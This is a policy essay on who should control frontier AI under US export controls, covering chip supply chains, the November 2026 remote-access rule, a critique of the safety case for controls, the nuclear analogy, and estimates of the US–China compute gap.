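# Who should control frontier AI under export restrictions: the United States, its allies, or the United States and China

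## Export controls and what they let a state control

An export control is a law or order that requires a government licence before a good, a service or information goes to a foreign country or person. Governments have long used such controls to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from hostile states. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly against China and mainly by restricting the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The restrictions limit which states can build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and so raise the question of which states should be able to build it. Some people want only the United States to have that ability. Others would include American allies, have the United States and China share control, or admit any state that accepts common rules. Carrying out any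 of these proposals depends on a supply chain that runs through at least half a dozen countries, and on American rules that have changed direction several times in four years.

### Why governments restrict chips

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. A developer trains a model by running it on huge amounts of text, images and other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A finished model also uses compute to produce each answer, a process called inference. Models that reason at length or work for hours as agents use far more compute for this than the chatbots of a few years ago. A country short of chips can therefore train fewer strong models and run fewer copies of the ones it has.

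Developers also need ideas and data, but governments can't easily control either. A training method fits into a short paper, and engineers who change employers take it with them. Much of the data comes from the public internet. Copying either costs almost nothing, and a government that banned their export would usually learn of a violation too late to reverse it. A chip, by contrast, is in one place at a time, and a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them or more, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Newer chips do the same work for less power and money, so a country that loses its supply falls behind even if it keeps the chips it has. Very few companies can make them. The contrast is one of degree, since smugglers do move chips and export law covers some kinds of technical information, but it explains why the controls concentrate on hardware.

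AI safety researchers took up this idea before governments did. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay that opposes the controls, traces it to people who worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, and cites a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as an early statement. According to the essay, the concern narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to misuse by China, and Biden administration officials then combined it with their own interest in "choke point" technologies. Officials have since given both safety and rivalry as reasons for the controls. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The newest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, is *Addressing Remote Access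 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it is meant to prevent.

### Who can refuse what

American companies, most often Nvidia, usually design advanced AI chips. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Japanese and American firms supply other production machines. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. The consulting firm Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches a customer.

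Each country on this route can refuse something. The United States can forbid Nvidia to sell a chip and American toolmakers to sell a machine. It also claims authority over goods that foreigners make abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, American export law can apply to a product if the product, or the equipment used to make it, depends on American technology or software. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a country-by-country review of the relevant law written by the Washington think tank CSIS early in the second Trump administration, concludes that the December 2024 version of the rule treats effectively every chip in the world as American in origin. The rule therefore lets an official in Washington decide whether a Taiwanese factory's product may go to a buyer in Malaysia.

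The Netherlands can restrict exports of ASML's machines. In June 2023 it began requiring export licences for chipmaking equipment that no international list covered, using a clause of European Union law that lets member states act on public security grounds. Japan did the same that year for 23 types of equipment, under a 1949 foreign trade act. South Korea could restrict memory chips, and Taiwan could restrict chip manufacturing. These governments mostly lack powers that reach beyond their own borders. CSIS found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that none except Taiwan, in part, applied controls on advanced chips to China as a whole. The European Union had no power to blacklist particular foreign companies except through sanctions. Japan had a blacklist, but only for firms connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

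CSIS also concluded that allies could do more with their existing laws, and that willingness and enforcement staff matter as much as statutes. An American official conceded after the first American controls that they "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Trade is an obvious source of allies' reluctance. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, recalls that when Washington persuaded Japan to restrict equipment in 2023, some in Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers on whom Japanese firms depend. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had already warned in 2022 that his country "won't just swallow this". Since 2020 China has passed at least five laws that expand its economic weapons, several of them modelled on American practice, and in 2025 it responded to American controls by restricting exports of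 rare earths and other critical minerals.

### Four levers and three powers

A state can grant or refuse access to frontier AI at four points, called levers here: chipmaking equipment, chips, data centres and models.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are the slowest to take effect. If a state withholds lithography machines, a rival keeps the chips it has and can keep running the machines already delivered, but its chip production is limited until it can build such machines itself. Withholding chips takes effect sooner, within a year or two, because it caps the compute a country can install, but it requires constant enforcement because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. The American controls of 2022 and 2023 combined both methods to target China's ability to "purchase" and "manufacture" advanced chips, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

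Data centres house thousands of chips that work together, and their owners often rent that capacity to customers over a network. A company that cannot import chips can instead rent computing power in a foreign data centre, an arrangement that export lawyers call remote access. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that this brings computing power into China while the chips stay abroad. An operator can cut off a tenant in an afternoon, so restricting access works faster than restricting chip exports, provided that the operator knows who the tenant is and wants to act.

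Models are the hardest to control. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets customers send it questions can close their accounts. But once it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no government can take the files back. Even a closed model can be partly copied through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the original's skill for much less than it would cost to develop that skill afresh. Controls on machines and chips barely affect distillation, because it requires some compute and accounts with the stronger model's provider, but no stolen weights or restricted chips.

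"Control" of AI can mean three different powers, and a state with power over exports does not necessarily have all of them. They are the ability to deny the technology to others, the ability to use it, and a say in decisions about it, such as how capable a model developers should train, what tests it must pass before release and who gets access afterwards. The Dutch government has a great deal of power to deny the technology because nobody can replace ASML, but that gives it no frontier model and no vote when an American company decides what to train next. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor can use the technology but has neither of the other powers, and it can use the chips only while the company renting them out and that company's suppliers allow it.

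In the United States, different people hold the three powers. The government can deny chips to foreigners. Private companies own most of the chips and the leading models, and they make most decisions about training and release. Companies can also deny access on their own, as Nvidia did in November 2026 when it stopped sales to China of chips that the US government had cleared. "American control of frontier AI" can therefore mean that Washington blocks others, that Americans have the best models, or that an American government decides what developers may do, and a person can favour one of these and oppose another.

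### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the first comprehensive controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, some chipmaking equipment, and certain activities by American citizens and firms in support of Chinese chipmaking. CSIS calls this a reversal of nearly thirty years of trade policy. Nvidia responded by selling China slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits, but the Bureau judged that these gave "nearly comparable" ability to train models. In October 2023 it widened the controls to cover these chips and more equipment. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment, and added 140 companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods.

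In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with easier terms for trusted allies. It also created the first control on the weights of certain closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's abstract. A companion rule, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required chip factories and packaging firms to check more closely whom they were making advanced chips for. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. They never had to, because that month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and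 allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Policy on direct sales to China also changed repeatedly in this period. In April 2025 Washington banned exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to fit the earlier limits and that is useful mainly for inference. It reversed course in July, and in August it agreed to license the sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump approved sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. The formal rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January 2026, directed officials to review applications for the H200 and its equivalents case by case instead of presuming refusal. An applicant must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not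 exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' premises outside China, such as those in Kuala Lumpur.

Pressure to tighten export controls grew during 2026. Guidance in May dealt with shipments to Chinese-owned entities abroad, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three more China-focused controls to the annual defence bill. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre chips to China in the third quarter but was no longer shipping them. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) did not attribute the halt to any new prohibition. The company's chair said national security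 dynamics were changing its market. It is uncertain how long the halt will last. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, had argued for selling to China before he resigned in November, and *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported on 30 November that he was back in the job.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Department of Commerce released its long-promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The replacement took effect on 19 November. Its main purpose is to close the gap left by remote access, which it does in two ways that press accounts have tended to conflate.

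Under one part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers unusually likely to be transit points to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The rule also lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter licensing.

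The other part concerns who uses the chips, and it applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, of which China is by far the most important here. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit comes to roughly 760 of them:

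12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That threshold is small by frontier standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips of about the same rating, which is nearly three times the threshold. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together. Operators can still serve Chinese customers below it, and they can serve the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which the Bureau has exempted, at any scale.

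Export rules are harder to apply to chips that have already been exported, so the Bureau puts pressure on the operators instead. A data centre that was supplying significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This threat is weaker against an operator that doesn't want more chips, although the government could also put such an operator on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster adds that the Bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are open to challenge, so some of them may be tested in court.

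The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured at foundries such as TSMC, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Most of the Diffusion Rule was never in operation, but its repeal also ends the control on model weights. The company that made a closed model again decides who may use it, apart from individual orders such as the one of June 2026 on the models of the American company Anthropic.

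US agencies did not agree on this rule. The official announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes an unusual remark that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. (An executive order now prescribes the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took the remark as proof that the Department of Commerce had resisted to the end. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the treasury secretary said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and that Commerce had blocked them. The government did blacklist it on 24 November. US control over chip exports is therefore divided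 among several departments that disagree about China, and which of them prevails can change within a month.

### A rented cluster in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese AI company rents 5,000 H200 chips from a Malaysian operator in Johor to train a model. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan with machines from ASML.

Before November 2026, nobody along this route had a reason to refuse. The Dutch government lets ASML supply TSMC because Taiwan is not a target of the controls. In practice, Nvidia could sell to the Malaysian operator without a licence, because the worldwide licence requirement existed only in the unenforced Diffusion Rule. Export law did not cover the rental itself. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network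 was not an export. If the Chinese company had tried to buy the same chips for its own building in Johor, officials would have applied a presumption of denial. By renting, it got the same compute and needed only the operator's permission.

The 5,000 chips, at about 79 million units, now put the operator at more than six times the threshold. If the chips are already running, the operator must get a licence or drop the tenant by February. If it does neither, it could lose future supplies. If it hasn't bought the chips yet, it needs a licence both because they are going to Malaysia and because a Chinese company will use them. An American operator in Johor would need one only for the second reason.

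| Lever | Before the November 2026 rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could withhold machines from China, but had no wish to withhold them from TSMC | No change for TSMC |
| Chips | Nvidia chose its Malaysian customers | Washington licenses sales to Malaysia, except to American companies |
| Data centre | The operator chose its tenants, and Malaysia could have overruled it | Washington also decides on large Chinese tenants, through its hold on future chips |
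| Model | The Chinese company owns what it trains | No change |

Almost all of the gain in the table goes to Washington, as greater power to deny access. Taiwan supplied the chip and the Netherlands supplied the machine that made it, but neither needed to approve the change. Malaysia could always have forbidden such rentals on its own soil, but it had good reasons not to. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A former project manager told him that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never be built, though this estimate comes from a single unnamed source.

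The Malaysian government has chosen to go along with the American rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister said on 18 November that operators should comply. After Megaspeed was blacklisted, the ministry had operators told not to host or serve the listed firms. Malaysia may also gain more control of its own. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that, a few days before the American rule came out, the minister said the country was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. Under such a law, the government could see who is renting what, which it needs to know before it can refuse anyone, whether at Washington's request or for its own reasons.

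If the operator ends the Chinese company's rental, the company loses the use of 5,000 chips. It can look for a smaller rental under the threshold, use Chinese-made chips, or try to distil an American model through ordinary accounts. It keeps any model it finished training in Johor, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, including the operator's next tenant.

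## The safety argument for export controls and the premise it leaves out

Many people support chip controls because they fear that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and have little interest in trade or military advantage. They think this danger, known as existential risk, grows as more organisations become able to build such systems. They see restricting chips as safety work in the same sense as testing a model before release. The AI policy essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends that view in reply to Zilan Qian's "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to this reply, Qian argues that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who equate the two set back the cause of safety in China and elsewhere.

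The essay rejects Qian's first claim but concedes much of the second. American researchers, it says, often assume that foreign colleagues will back the controls, because they reason roughly like this:

1. Everyone, of whatever nationality, has an interest in reducing existential risk.
2. Proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more states, companies or individuals, raises that risk.
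3. Export controls reduce proliferation.
4. So export controls reduce existential risk.
5. So everyone should support export controls.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth follows, other things being equal, but the fifth does not. The premises concern the number of holders, meaning states or coalitions that have frontier AI or can decide who else gets it. Any actual control also determines which states those are. According to the essay, the mistake is forgetting to ask "who gets to hold the keys". People can agree that few should have powerful AI and still disagree completely about which few. For example, nobody proposes reserving advanced chips for Switzerland, though that would reduce the number of holders as much as reserving them for the United States.

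To reach the conclusion, a supporter has to add a premise something like *everyone, including people in the states that lose the technology under the controls, has good reason to accept the states that keep it.* Some supporters do state such a premise. Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, singles out the Chinese Communist Party as "the regime that is most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism", and says the party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. Critics can then dispute the premise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A researcher who goes straight from existential risk to universal support skips this useful debate.

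The essay blurs this point when it proposes to widen "AI safety" beyond accidents to include what users do with the technology, such as mass surveillance and other human rights abuses. On the narrow meaning, Chinese and American researchers plausibly share the goal, but it gives no reason to prefer Washington to Beijing. On the wide meaning, safety may well favour Washington, but a Chinese colleague who wants to prevent human extinction hasn't thereby agreed to that wider goal. It is inconsistent to claim everyone's support on the narrow meaning and then use the wide one to decide who should control frontier AI. The disagreement with Qian is therefore partly about what "safety work" means. Chip controls may count if it means whatever lowers the risk, but not if it means work that people of any nationality could be expected to join.

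### A shared interest among other interests

The claim that everyone has an interest in avoiding catastrophe is fairly well supported. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the people behind CnAISDA, a Chinese network of AI safety institutions, appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk and may be influencing China's leaders. A scholar at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, wrote in May 2026 that AI safety is one of the few areas where the United States and China can still cooperate constructively.

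But people who want to avoid extinction also want other things, and a policy that reduces the risk can still hurt some of them far more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that chip controls cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Americans and Chinese citizens would both get that benefit, but Americans would also gain a commercial and military lead, while Chinese citizens would face slower growth and more exposure to American pressure. A Chinese official could believe the figures, care about human survival, and still oppose the policy. The essay similarly says that controls create winners and losers, and it borrows a saying from Qian, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's position shapes what they think.

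In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected the proposal. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who went further, saying that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. That is unfair to people who worry about losing control of AI, but it is an understandable reading of a proposal that would slow everyone and also withhold chips from one country.

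### Whether fewer holders are safer

There is a simple case for keeping the number low. Suppose each holder has the same chance, *q*, of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that one holder's accident makes another's no more or less likely. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 5%, the total is 5% with one holder, 9.75% with two and about 23% with five. The total depends only on *q* and the number of holders, so replacing the United States with China doesn't change it. To choose between them on these grounds, someone would have to show that one country's *q* is lower.

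It also matters whether *q* stays the same as the number of holders changes. Rivalry may raise it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial competition can turn into a race to the bottom, and states can race too. If haste raised *q* to 8% for each of two rivals, the total would be about 15%. But a holder may also become more dangerous without rivals. A sole holder with a *q* of 10% would be slightly worse than two holders at 5% each. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. They show only that whether fewer holders are safer depends on how a holder behaves once it has no rivals.

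One reason for doubt is that a state with a decisive technology has a strong motive to hide its accidents, and outsiders can't correct a fault they don't know about. In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military cause until 1992. Denying access can also hamper people who work on defences. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that open access to strong models helps to protect critical infrastructure. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that American rules against the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. None of this proves that wide access is safer, because tools that help defenders usually help attackers too.

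Whoever controls frontier AI may also misuse it. A commentator in Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy* writes that governments pursue "national security" to maintain and expand state power, often in ways that make people less safe. Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of conduct that fits this description, but any government with a long lead in AI and few restraints might act the same way.

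Those restraints had a small test in the United States in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday (Schneider, 2026, *Emergency Pod*). The Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter, apparently after a report that users could get around the model's safeguards. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restriction.

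Transformer objects that the government acted in one evening, on verbal evidence, and without a stated threshold, written reasons or any route of appeal, though someone who fears AI might find it reassuring that a government could act so fast. Officials have also noticed that export law gives them power over companies at home. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said that export controls can keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A user whom one government cuts off can turn to a supplier in another country, if there is one. Concentrating frontier AI in a single country removes that option, and the argument for few holders has to account for that loss.

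None of this refutes the premise that proliferation raises risk. Ten states able to build dangerous AI are very probably worse than two. Whether two are worse than one depends on whether rivalry adds more danger than a monopoly would, and a policy that excludes only China from the frontier is mostly a choice between two such states and one.

### Whether controls stop proliferation or delay it

Governments that restrict technology have usually hoped to gain time. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, a review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of American export controls, describes the Cold War policy as an effort to secure "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union. The chip controls have much the same purpose. An expert comment in Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says they are meant to slow China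 and give American developers more time, but that restrictions on chips and hardware won't on their own prevent China from building advanced AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further, saying that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology policy, estimates how such a delay might develop. If Washington strictly policed smuggling and remote access and withdrew its licences for the H200 chip, American installed compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. By 2030, under the same policy, the ratio would be 17 if China's own chip production grew slowly, but only 5 if it grew well. That last ratio is smaller than the one expected in 2027 without the stricter policy.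 These are scenarios, and they compare amounts of compute rather than measure a lead in months. They suggest that the long-run effect of the controls depends heavily on China's chip production.

Chip controls have even less effect on open-weight models that already exist. They can limit how many organisations reach the frontier in future, but anyone with a modest server can still run the models that have been published.

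A more defensible premise is that export controls delay the arrival of new holders. If researchers needed five years to learn how to control very capable systems, a five-year delay would be as good as prevention, provided that someone used the time for that research. Amodei wants to use it that way, and Rhodium Group describes the reasoning that links his proposal to the controls, which is that the United States can slow its own development only if China slows as well. Other Americans would use the lead to go faster. Qi reported that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States could not impose a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China. Under his policy the controls could still delay China, but Americans would reach the dangerous systems just as soon and with no more preparation. People in other countries,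 who are asked to accept the controls for the sake of safety, have no vote on which of these policies the United States adopts.

The essay also says the safety case for limiting Chinese frontier models is unclear, because models at the time of writing seemed well below the threshold of danger. That judgement now looks outdated. In June 2026 American officials thought two models dangerous enough to keep from every foreigner, although CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks they overstated the increase in risk.

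### If the supply chain ran through China

Swapping the two countries is one way to test which reasons the argument depends on. Suppose that only a company in Shanghai can build the most advanced lithography machines, and that every American laboratory depends on chips from Shenzhen. Officials in Beijing say that existential risk rises with the number of developers, that American companies are racing one another for profit, and that an American president could use AI for surveillance or war. They ban chip sales to American laboratories and invite American safety researchers to help enforce the ban.

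The numbered premises are as true in this hypothetical world as in the real one, so anyone who accepts the argument as it stands should help Beijing. Most American researchers would presumably refuse, and their reasons would show what other premises they had relied on.

If fewer developers means fewer chances of an accident, that is a reason for a Chinese ban as well as an American one. So is the hope that a country with a comfortable lead will take its time, because China could do that as easily as the United States could. Under a Chinese ban, however, the national advantage would go to China. An American who supports controls because they keep America strong has an intelligible reason, but he can't offer it to a colleague in Beijing.

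Reasons about political systems need more care because they can take two forms. One is that our own government is the one to trust, but both Washington and Beijing could say this, so it doesn't settle who should control AI. The other is that power over AI should go to governments that voters can remove, courts can overrule and journalists can investigate. Either government could fail that standard. It still applies if the two countries swap roles, and it would count against the imagined Chinese ban for the same reason that it counts in favour of the real American one. Whether the United States meets the standard well enough is a question of fact, and the order of June 2026 is evidence that it does not.

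The claim that American laboratories are more careful could also be defended if its supporters examined the record on both sides. Chinese developers also answer to regulators. According to a May 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an applicant registering a generative AI system in China must document the sources of its training data, pass tests covering 31 safety risks, and file plans for handling forbidden output. Part of that list reflects political censorship, so its length is little evidence of who would keep better control of a very capable system.

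Part of the thought experiment has since come true. On 16 October 2026 China proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The restrictions could apply to models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed. The commerce ministry's reasons included preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control". Anyone who objects to proliferation itself should welcome the proposal, regardless of which country made it. Readers who suspect that Beijing's real concern is national advantage will understand why American safety arguments can sound self-interested in China. The two countries' positions still differ, because American laboratories don't depend on Chinese models the way Chinese laboratories depend on Nvidia. AsiaOne's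 *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft exempts access through application programming interfaces, which is how foreign customers usually use a model that stays on its developer's servers.

The June order also shut out America's allies, covering their citizens as fully as Chinese ones. Schneider's newsletter carried the complaint that Canadians could not use the new models while loopholes still let the chips behind them reach China, and CEPA called the resulting doubts about American reliability justified. Canadians do not dispute the aim of safety, but they were among the people denied access.

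### The nuclear comparison

The essay supports its position with an analogy to nuclear weapons and ranks three policies. The best is to keep the weapons from spreading while helping other countries with nuclear safety, such as the safety of power stations and waste. Preventing the spread without offering help comes second, and diplomacy without firm restrictions comes last. The analogy is a reasonable defence of combining denial with cooperation, but it doesn't show who should have the weapons, and the history of nuclear control offers little support for a single holder.

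The United States tried to remain the only country with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and so recognises all five countries (Russia has since taken the Soviet Union's place). The treaty's negotiators chose them by date, without asking which governments deserved to be trusted, and so included Mao's China in the middle of the Cultural Revolution.

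If states drew a similar line around frontier AI today, China would very likely be inside it. Even Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence that a technology can be kept to a small number of holders. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The United States and the Soviet Union did much to limit the spread together, at the height of their rivalry. This record suggests that limiting proliferation is worthwhile and doesn't require one side to win first.

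In return for giving up the bomb, states without nuclear weapons also got a treaty that recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Many are disappointed with the progress on disarmament, but they had a text to which they could hold the others. China has signed nothing comparable on chips. The essay comes close to such a bargain in suggesting that Washington could refuse to sell China any chips but let Chinese companies rent computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses, though it acknowledges that Beijing would probably find this condescending. The American rule of November 2026 instead restricted the rentals.

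A bargain like the nuclear one would be harder to strike for AI. Power stations run on uranium enriched far below the level a bomb needs, so inspectors can allow the fuel and forbid weapons-grade material. The same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, and a single model may be able to do both. Countries also don't grow richer by operating more warheads, but a country that loses access to frontier AI may lose much of an industry as well as the military uses.

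Even help with safety, the cooperative half of the essay's preferred policy, has a complicated history with nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers had a reason not to share them with Pakistan. They feared that a government with firmer control over its weapons would keep them closer to readiness, increasing the overall danger. RAND sees a similar problem in AI, where better safeguards may lead a developer to move faster, and more controllable systems are more likely to be used in sensitive military and civilian roles.

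## How much control the restrictions give in practice

By late 2026 the United States had at least seven times as much AI compute as China, yet on most measures its best public models were only about three to seven months ahead. Export controls restrict access to compute, but whether one state can shut another out of frontier AI depends on the lead in models. Chinese developers have kept that lead much smaller than their share of the world's chips would suggest.

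### Who has the compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Other estimates are close. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Epoch counts chips by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Johor count as Malaysian.

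The controls don't explain the whole gap. All the other countries together received only about 18% of the compute, even though most faced far looser restrictions than China did. Money explains a good part of the gap. Brookings points out that Chinese laboratories are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

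Anthropic cites a study that forecasts an American advantage of roughly 11 times, and Rhodium Group forecasts 12 times for 2027. Both forecasts assume that Washington tightens its restrictions, so neither describes the current advantage.

### What China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance, the unit that American export rules use. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives about the same figure for 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, 1.5 million against 6 million, and that Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two ratios gives roughly 4%.

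They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Chinese equivalents probably won't arrive before the 2030s. Huawei is trying to compensate with larger chips, designs suited to the less precise arithmetic that AI models tolerate, and systems that link 8,192 chips. It also plans to stack circuits, but its AI chips won't use that technique until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to have it in 2028.

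These are forecasts of production. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how much computing power Huawei has already installed at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building, calculated how much computing power those units could cool, and inferred from sales estimates which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

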